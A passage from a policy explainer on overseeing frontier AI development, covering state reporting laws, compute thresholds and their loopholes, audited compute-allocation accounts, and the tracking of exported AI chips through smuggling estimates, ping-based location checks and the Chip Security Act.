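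New York is building the most capacity. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will run the register and receive the reports, and the developers on the register will pay its costs. A research centre at Binghamton, funded by $55 million in donations and state capital, will evaluate advanced models and help review frameworks. The attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). None of this has been tested in a real case yet, and a spokesperson declined to say how the state would act against companies that failed to register. In California and Illinois, the reports go to emergency-management agencies, which know how to respond to disasters but have had little reason to study AI models. These agencies also compete with the companies for the same few experts. Since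 working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

From January 2027, California's office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the critical incidents it has reviewed. Under the current definition of a critical incident, the first report could list none for a year in which AI models broke into several organisations.

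## Can measuring computation reveal who is building powerful models?

California and the EU decide which models need the closest attention by counting the arithmetic operations used to train them. The operations are harmless in themselves, and a law could instead use a model's abilities, its number of users or its developer's budget. But when governments began writing these rules, computation seemed the easiest of these for an outsider to observe.

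### Why compute?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest early case for monitoring compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, which makes them hard to track or withhold. A chip, however, is a physical object that can serve only one customer at a time, and whoever holds it can deny a user access. Manufacturers also publish each chip's speed, so an official who knows how many chips a company has can calculate the most computation it could do.

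Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Only about 140 data centres had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023, and one manufacturer makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, so regulators could start counting from a small number of sites and suppliers.

The amount of compute used to train a model also gave some indication of its abilities. Training compute for notable AI systems had doubled about every six months since 2010, because developers kept getting better models by using more of it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that this made regulation easier to design. As long as most gains came from enlarging pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, regulators could see which companies were scaling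 up and roughly predict what their next models could do.

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data were mostly biological sequences. No publicly known model had reached 10²⁶ at the time. The order ended in January 2025, but California later adopted the 10²⁶ threshold.

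### Two models and two thresholds

By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per training token, a model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and one with 70 billion weights, trained on the same text, needs

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

| Model | Share of the EU threshold (10²⁵) | Share of California's threshold (10²⁶) | Time on 20,000 chips |
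|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion weights | 360 per cent | 36 per cent | About 52 days |
| 70 billion weights | 63 per cent | 6.3 per cent | About 9 days |

The larger model is well above the EU's threshold and well below California's. The smaller one is below both, but would exceed the EU's if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

The last column assumes that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the earlier examples. Developers can also calculate the total from the chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow both methods. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes one of the Commission's examples, a model that used 370,000 hours of chip time and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That implies about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, close to the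 assumed rate.

The two methods draw on different records. The developer has the number of weights and tokens, while a cloud provider has the chip-hours. An authority with both could check one against the other, much as Denmark's tax office checks a worker's return against the employer's.

The guidelines accept estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold. If a report falls between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be above or below the threshold.

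### What counts as training?

Sastry and colleagues describe compute as easy to measure, report and verify. That holds for chips and hours, but someone still has to decide which hours belong to a particular model. The European Commission tells developers to count all the compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic data, which is training text generated by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the compute used for all 100.

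Developers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results they discard, and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training. If safety tests counted, a developer near the threshold could stay under it by testing less. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes three aims for an accounting standard: avoiding this incentive, leaving little room for gaming, and giving consistent results across companies and countries.

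Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise harder cases, such as a training run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, or a model that goes on learning after release. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a second model below the threshold. A legislature could write a rule for each case, but American states might write different rules, and a model could then be covered in one state and exempt in another.

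### What the number misses

The largest omissions are inference and distillation, because either can let a model below the threshold do the work of one above it.

A model trained to reason at length before answering usually does better the longer it reasons, so the same model can perform at very different levels depending on how much compute its user pays for. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1, in September 2024. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) includes results from a reasoning test run by ARC Prize, where performance did not plateau as compute rose by a factor of 10,000.

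Inference takes very little computation compared with training. The 70-billion-weight model needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a thousand-token answer. Ten thousand times as much is 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about an hour on one chip. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any duty to inference.

This has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a model of GPT-4's generation could make good use of 100,000 times its normal inference compute, because getting past a plateau takes researchers a lot of work. Extra reasoning for millions of users also takes a great many chips, which appear in someone's records. But a law can't easily fix the gap by adding inference to the total, because the total would then depend on how people used the model, and a developer couldn't know at release whether the law applied.

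Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Under the EU guidelines, the compute that produced the outputs counts towards the new model, but the compute that trained the older "parent" model doesn't. Suppose the 400-billion-weight model writes a trillion tokens of private training text for the 70-billion-weight model:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Original training of the smaller model | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
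| Writing the text (2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion) | 0.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Training on the text (6 × 70 billion × 1 trillion) | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Total that counts | 7.5 × 10²⁴ |

The smaller model stays below 10²⁵. If the parent's training counted too, the total would be about 4.4 × 10²⁵. Leaving out the parent's training does little harm when the parent is on the market, because its developer then has duties for it. The omission matters more if the developer keeps the parent in-house and sells only the smaller model.

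Smaller models have come close to larger ones in performance. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o1-mini, a much smaller version of o1, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and that o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in both subjects a few months after o1's release. They doubt that either small model reached 10²⁶ FLOP. These comparisons don't separate the effects of distillation, better methods and longer reasoning.

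Better algorithms weaken a threshold more gradually, by reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that this compute falls to a third each year. A developer could then match the 400-billion-weight model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP after one year, and with less than the EU's threshold after about 14 months. A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more models. Developers at the frontier have also tended to use more compute whenever they could, so their largest models should remain above a fixed threshold even as weaker companies build more capable models below it.

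The later stages of training, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are a smaller problem if the rules count their compute. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. The later stages once took about 1 per cent of training compute. By 2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent and expected it to rise. If the formula covers only pretraining and later stages make up 20 per cent of the total, the 70-billion-weight model would have used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a share of 50 per cent, it would have used 1.26 × 10²⁵, and an official relying on the formula would wrongly conclude that it was exempt.

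Later training by another company is harder to detect by measuring compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used for pretraining, so a company can change how a large model behaves without reaching any frontier threshold. The EU has a separate rule for companies that modify models.

Spreading a training run over several sites can make it harder to detect, but the total computation stays the same, so an honest developer would still report it. Executive Order 14110 also required companies to report large clusters, but only those in a single data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 chips rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) tests the assumption that frontier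 training needs such large, detectable clusters, and argues that regulators have to plan for runs that don't use them.

### A filter, or the wrong target?

In a 2024 passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, the researcher Sara Hooker argues that compute thresholds written into law are shortsighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". The evidence since then has mostly supported Hooker's premise about compute and risk. The o1 model, released only months after Hooker's paper, showed that a developer could make a large advance without simply enlarging pretraining.

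The main reply is that a threshold only has to pick out models for a closer look. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), call it one tool among many. They consider it misguided to ask whether tests of ability would make a better threshold, since regulators can use both. One practical advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject compute thresholds, but they also warn that replacing them with tests would give companies a reason not to look for dangerous results, since finding one would bring them under the law.

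EU law treats its threshold as a filter. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to match the most advanced models, but its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. This answers much of Hooker's objection in principle, but in practice the Commission needs some reason to look at a low-compute model, and the developer doesn't have to report that the model exists.

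A compute threshold also stops being a useful filter if too many models exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10²⁶, with more added each year than the year before. At the pace of METR's eight-week investigation at Anthropic, one team would need about 25 years to investigate 165 models. Raising the threshold would shorten the list but exempt even more small, capable models.

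### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would place duties on companies. Their sample wording covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based on compute spending alone. By their count, five to ten American firms were working at the frontier in 2025.

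They argue that these firms change much more slowly than their models, and that a legislator without technical training can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods. Some dangers also have little to do with any one model. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign spy, or run hundreds of small models together as a system more capable than any of them alone. A rule about the company could cover both dangers, which fall outside rules about individual models.

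A spending test would cover a well-funded start-up that escapes the main duties in California's law because it sells nothing. Spending is also easier to verify than FLOP, since auditors already examine company accounts.

A $1 billion spending threshold could miss a company that trains only one large model. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Distillation makes the problem worse, because it lets a firm with a modest budget build on the work of a rich one. Companies could also divide their research among affiliates, as French firms could divide their staff, although Ball and Ramakrishnan would allow the law to treat closely related companies as a group.

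A spending test identifies the companies most likely to have several powerful models, including models below the compute threshold, but it can miss a smaller company that trains one very large model, which a compute threshold can catch. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the possibility of a mixed law in which a large training run brings the whole company under supervision. Neither test would find a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model for a dangerous purpose.

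### What a cloud provider can report

All of these rules rely on the developer to declare its compute or spending. Sastry and colleagues suggested that cloud providers report as well. A provider can use its billing records to calculate the most computing a customer could have done. If a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the customer can't have performed more than 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations on them. The provider can then rule out that the customer trained a model above the EU threshold on those chips alone.

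It is harder to show that a large customer did train a powerful model. A customer could use the same 20,000 chips for 52 days to train the 400-billion-weight model or to answer questions from the public. Providers also host plenty of work that isn't AI. To distinguish these uses, they would have to examine what customers run, which could expose trade secrets and personal data. Sastry and colleagues list privacy-preserving monitoring as a possible solution, and would exclude small users altogether. A provider also can't see what a customer rents elsewhere. If a developer divides a training run between two providers, only an authority that receives reports from both can calculate the total.

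The United States came close to requiring such reports. Executive Order 14110 called for cloud providers to report foreign customers who used enough compute to train a model above its threshold. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would also have made providers verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do. The department hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. Even if the rule had taken effect, it would not have covered American developers renting from American providers, and companies can also rent data centres abroad.

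Cloud providers are often tied to the developers they would report on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, and Sastry and colleagues found that most major developers of large models were subsidiaries or partners of these companies. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and competes with it. Google would lose a large customer if Anthropic left, but it might also want a rival closely supervised.

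Some developers have no outside compute provider. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI typically get their compute from their parent companies. A report from Google on Google DeepMind would therefore be self-reporting. The remaining outside sources are the chip seller, the builder of the data centre and the electricity supplier. An authority could use their records to check the company's total compute, but not how the company divided it between training and other uses.

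### An audited account of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check that division. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the type of work, the chip-hours and the person or AI agent that started it. It would convert chip-hours from different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish each purpose's share about every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify the figures.

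In a made-up example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on research and development that makes its models more capable. Serving customers takes 19 per cent, monitoring for misuse 4 per cent and other research 4 per cent. Another 2 per cent goes on customer requests that the company later uses for training, and 7 per cent is idle. Unlike a threshold, this breakdown would include inference, experiments and distillation that contribute to a more capable model. It would also show a company's research effort before any single run became large.

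Dean and Larsen designed the account to support a slowdown, with companies moving compute from this research to customers and safety work. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI systems improving their successors, by about a year. A regulator could use the account without adopting the cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs something similar, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

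The sorting is the weak point. If auditors can confirm the total but not the categories, a company can shift research into a category that nobody restricts, just as Ecuadorian firms raised their unverified costs. Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of research that increases ability. One of their safeguards is for each report to describe perhaps 30 projects from the other categories, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 6 per cent of the compute in those categories were mislabelled, the chance that the sample included at least one such project would be

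1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%

though a reader would still have to recognise it from the company's description.

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown. They say additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies were under heavy pressure to cheat. They published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail, so the figure is best read as an estimate of how a proposed system might perform.

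If the margin is 6 per cent of all compute, it would be good enough for some purposes. For the developer with 100,000 chips in the earlier example, 6 per cent of a month's computing is about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost exactly what the 70-billion-weight model needs. The company would have to use the whole margin for about six months to train the 400-billion-weight model unnoticed. With a million chips, it could do so in under three weeks. The same margin could also let a company that reported using 15 per cent of its compute for restricted research actually use 21 per cent, two-fifths more than the cap allowed.

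The penalties for lying would matter as much as the method. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the account in the safety framework California already requires, but they want it to move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with stronger penalties.

Lifland divides the auditors' work into two tasks: confirming that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and confirming that the company has no others. Job logs help only with the first task. For the second, auditors would need to know how many chips the company had bought and where each one had gone.

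## Can regulators know where AI chips are?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. These controls are the best-documented attempt to track a physical input to AI after its sale. Tracking exported chips is similar to auditing whether a developer owns undeclared chips, because both require accounting for every chip.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export controls on AI chips. According to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, thinks these methods catch smugglers but could never stop smuggling completely. He thinks the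 realistic aim is to find and break up the large rings.

### Each sale loses information

A designer such as Nvidia has a manufacturer make its chips, usually in Taiwan. A server maker builds the chips into machines and may sell the machines to a distributor, which sells them to a reseller, which sells them to the company that will use them. Since American companies have most of their chips made abroad, a chip can go from factory to foreign customer without passing through American customs.

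Each seller knows its own customer but not necessarily the next one. Nvidia knows which server maker bought a chip, the server maker knows which distributor took the finished machine, and only the reseller may know who plugged it in. Suppose, for illustration, that each of four sellers keeps and passes on an accurate record for 95 per cent of the chips it handles. Nvidia could then trace

0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

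of its chips to their users. Out of a million chips, about 185,000 would be untraceable even if nobody had smuggled any.

Invoices can also obscure where chips are. Caro (2026) points out in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* that in its 2025 financial year Nvidia attributed $23.7 billion, or 18 per cent of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but shipped less than 2 per cent there. Those customers had more than $20 billion of products delivered elsewhere. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is legal and common. It now reports revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters, which is more useful to investors but still doesn't show where the chips are.

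Everyone in the chain also earns money from the sale. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smuggling was taking place. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

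Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that American officials had also hidden tracking devices in some chip shipments. These devices don't depend on paperwork, but officials use them only on shipments they already consider risky.

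### Two customs records of one shipment

When goods cross a border legally, the exporting and importing countries should each record them. Economists call a comparison of the two records "mirror statistics." A large mismatch suggests that someone has left goods out of one record or described them differently.

The best-known study of this kind is *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), by the economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei. They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in 1998 with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and found that the gap grew by about 3 per cent for every extra percentage point of Chinese tax on the product. Suppose Hong Kong recorded $100 million in exports of a lightly taxed product and China recorded $90 million in imports. If the tax were ten points higher, their result implies that China would record only about $67 million.

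Gaps in trade figures have many innocent causes, including shipping costs, delays and goods that pass through a third country. But there is no obvious reason these would create larger gaps for highly taxed products, so the pattern across products is much better evidence of evasion than any single gap. Fisman and Wei also found that the gap for a product was larger when similar products had lower taxes, which suggests importers were relabelling goods as well as understating their value.

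With smuggled AI servers, the gap should run the other way. A Chinese importer breaks no Chinese law by buying them and has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but a seller in, say, Malaysia has a strong reason not to declare where they are going. Suppose China recorded $4 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia recorded only $1 billion of server exports to China. Malaysia's records would then be missing $3 billion of exports.

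Something other than smuggling could explain the gap. Import figures normally include freight and insurance and export figures don't, but adding 10 per cent for these would raise Malaysia's total only to $1.1 billion. Differences in how the countries assign goods to trading partners could matter much more. China generally records the country where a product was made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. The two customs offices might also classify the same machine differently, one as a server and the other as computer parts.

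Even if a server did travel from Malaysia to China without a matching export record, the shipment might be legal under American rules. Many servers contain no AI chips, and for much of 2024 and 2025 Nvidia could lawfully sell China the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed to comply with the controls. A gap like this would be a good reason to investigate, but it wouldn't reliably show how many chips smugglers had moved. A test closer to Fisman and Wei's would check whether the gap was larger for restricted servers than for ordinary ones, and whether it grew when the United States tightened its rules. Customs categories may be too broad for this test, since one code can cover both kinds of server.

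### From known cases to a total

Other investigators count individual cases. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that studies illicit networks, reported that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It used trade records to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that had gone through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

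In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors in March 2026 charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro, a large American server maker, with conspiring to ship $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers. The indictment did not name the company, as the think tank FDD (2026) notes. The 50 shipments that C4ADS counted are worth about half of one per cent of that amount. But C4ADS included only chips that the documents explicitly mentioned, and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

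Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The most detailed public estimate of the total is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compares its figures with two earlier estimates, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, and one from the newsletter ChinaTalk. Because newer chips are faster, Epoch AI also converts each total into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. The estimators think each range in brackets has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true figure.

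| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024 and 2025 | 378,000 (191,000 to 1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 466,000 (211,000 to 1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 is not directly comparable to Epoch AI's 466,000, because the first is in H100 equivalents and the second is in chips. Epoch AI's central figure would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and enough to train 33 models like the earlier 400-billion-weight example at the same time, with 20,000 chips for each.

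Epoch AI first added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases account for nearly 90 per cent of this. One is the Supermicro indictment, which states that $510 million worth of servers reached China and implies elsewhere that at least half of the full $2.5 billion worth did. The other is Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia catalogued the company's equipment, it found the equivalent of some 86,000. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 or so went to China. Huang told the Senate that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating. C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

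To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. It settled on about 25 per cent, with a plausible range from 10 to 80, partly by borrowing detection rates from studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that 130,000 of the H100 equivalents in the known cases really did reach China. The total would then be

130,000 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 160,000

if investigators find 80 per cent of smuggling, 520,000 if they find 25 per cent, and 1.3 million if they find 10 per cent. The same evidence can support totals that differ by a factor of eight. Feldgoise makes the same point by comparing smuggling to an iceberg of which nobody knows how much is under water.

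Epoch AI therefore made a second estimate from sales in China, multiplying the number of dealers in smuggled chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, but plausible annual sales per dealer ranged from about 200 to 12,000 chips. The central estimate was about 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the known cases. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and the second method follows CNAS's model, which ChinaTalk also built on. This makes the three estimates in the table much less independent than they look.

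A statistician could estimate the total number of smuggled shipments from the overlap between two independent lists. Suppose prosecutors knew of 200 shipments, journalists knew of 100, and 50 appeared on both lists. Prosecutors would have found half of the journalists' shipments, so they would probably have found about half of all shipments, which puts the total at around 400. Nobody can do this for chips yet, because most reports don't contain enough detail to tell whether they describe the same shipment. For example, the Financial Times reported on $1 billion of smuggled chips that reached China in 2025, but Epoch AI can't tell how many of them were in the servers covered by the Supermicro indictment.

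### Timing a signal

Location verification would let an official check a chip's claimed location after the sale without relying on invoices. The main proposal measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key it holds. The server uses the signature to identify the chip.

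Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and no signal can make the trip faster. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the one-way trip took at most half of that, so

distance ≤ 200 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometres

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip inside a circle around the server with a radius of about 1,000 kilometres. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in mainland China, which is more than 1,800 kilometres away at its nearest point. A second server elsewhere would give a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap.

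A slow reply is much less informative. Cables rarely run straight and busy equipment delays signals, so a reply after 40 milliseconds might come from 4,000 kilometres away or from the building next door. The check can clear a chip but can't prove that someone has moved it. It also works less well near a border. Hanoi is only about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to get the chip's reply within 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. A chip that doesn't reply at all may be broken or still in a warehouse, and somebody has to find out why.

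The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, accepted this loss of precision in an early proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*. It judged signal delay to be much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to falsify, and still precise enough to enforce export controls. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that satellite signals also don't easily pass through data centre walls, and that researchers had already demonstrated the delay method on H100 chips. It quotes an IAPS estimate that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is at most half of one per cent of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. The estimate doesn't include the staff needed to follow up the results.

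### Inspectors or pings?

In October 2026, Feldgoise and CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published an assessment of five kinds of method: site visits by inspectors, inspection of chips that companies mail in, video inspection, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and measuring signal delay, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

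CSET judged methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some were also hard to verify or not accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the criteria, instead of prescribing one.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and calculated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it should find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

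A smaller example helps explain why. Suppose 1,000 data centres hold restricted chips and 20 of them have sent some to China. Inspectors who chose sites at random would have to visit about 950 to find 19 of the 20. If pings flagged 19 of the 20, along with ten innocent sites, inspectors could find the same 19 in 29 visits. CSET concludes that the best system would probably be pings plus a small number of inspections.

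The result is less conclusive than 10 million scenarios may suggest, because they all came from the same model with different inputs and would share any mistake in its structure. Feldgoise also says that pings have serious limitations, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost and risk would deter. The finding covers only the relative cost of two methods, not how much smuggling either would stop.

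An imperfect location check could still be a large improvement. The researcher Tao Burga writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after the first export. Even a list of chips that had stopped responding to checks would help BIS decide which of its many leads to follow.

Tech Policy Press objected in May 2025 that tracking chips was not feasible at scale and would reveal little. The first objection looks weaker since CSET's assessment, but the second is still a serious one. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location wouldn't show which. Chinese companies can also lawfully rent chips abroad. For broader AI oversight, a location ping doesn't show whether a training run has crossed a compute threshold.

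Pings alone also wouldn't show whether a developer had undeclared chips, because chips could be in the right country and still belong to someone other than the registered buyer. An auditor would need a record of ownership. IAPS suggested combining the delay check with a central register of chips, much as the French land survey paired its maps with a register of owners. Sellers would have to report every resale, or the register would soon be out of date.

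### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location checks on exported AI chips. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the original bill would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. This would be a weak form of third-party reporting, because exporters would be informing on their own customers.

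The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the bill's main provision, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year, instead of the original 180 days, to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export or transfer abroad. A year may be long enough, since Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists several methods that governments could introduce in about that time. But the requirement seems to apply only when a chip changes hands or crosses a border, so it would not cover chips that smugglers have already delivered.

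The department would choose from methods including pings, inspections and company statements. The last is self-reporting, so the law's value would depend heavily on this choice. Rehman, who has no legal training, also notes that the inspections must be "periodic" but need not be unannounced, unlike those used for nuclear sites.

By early December 2026 the bill had not become law. Its supporters were trying to pass it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely veto. In November, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* that a proposed amendment to the Senate's version would require mechanisms for verifying whether chips had been diverted. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip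 Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Senator Jim Banks said the measures were already in the Senate bill and urged colleagues to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing.

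The chip industry has opposed the bill mainly on practical grounds. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a feasibility study first. In March 2026 the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Changing a chip's design typically takes two or three years. Supporters reply that recent Nvidia chips already contain the key that tracking would require, so Nvidia would only have to update the chips' built-in software.

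Nvidia belongs to the association but seems to have been more confident in private that chips can be tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Representative Bill Foster, who said that Nvidia's staff had told him they could do what the bill required. This is only Foster's account of a conversation, and he is a cosponsor of the bill. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. His account is more believable because Nvidia has had a tool called Fleet Intelligence since December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. Huang told the Senate that the tool helps to detect smuggling. But if customers have to run it themselves, a regulator would get its information from the companies it was trying to check.

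The industry also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting American chips. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20 (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any hidden access or "kill switch". When senators moved to add the chip measures to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

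A delay check doesn't need a kill switch or access to the data a chip is processing. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly doesn't require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a set area. But a buyer in Malaysia or the Gulf has to trust that a later American law won't go further, and Foster intends to propose one that would. Under his plan, an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and someone would have to verify that licence before the chip could connect.

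## What happens when companies or their computing move to another country?

Even a perfect location check would not show who is renting a chip. Chinese AI developers have rented chips in South-East Asia that they could not have bought, and this was mostly lawful until November 2026.

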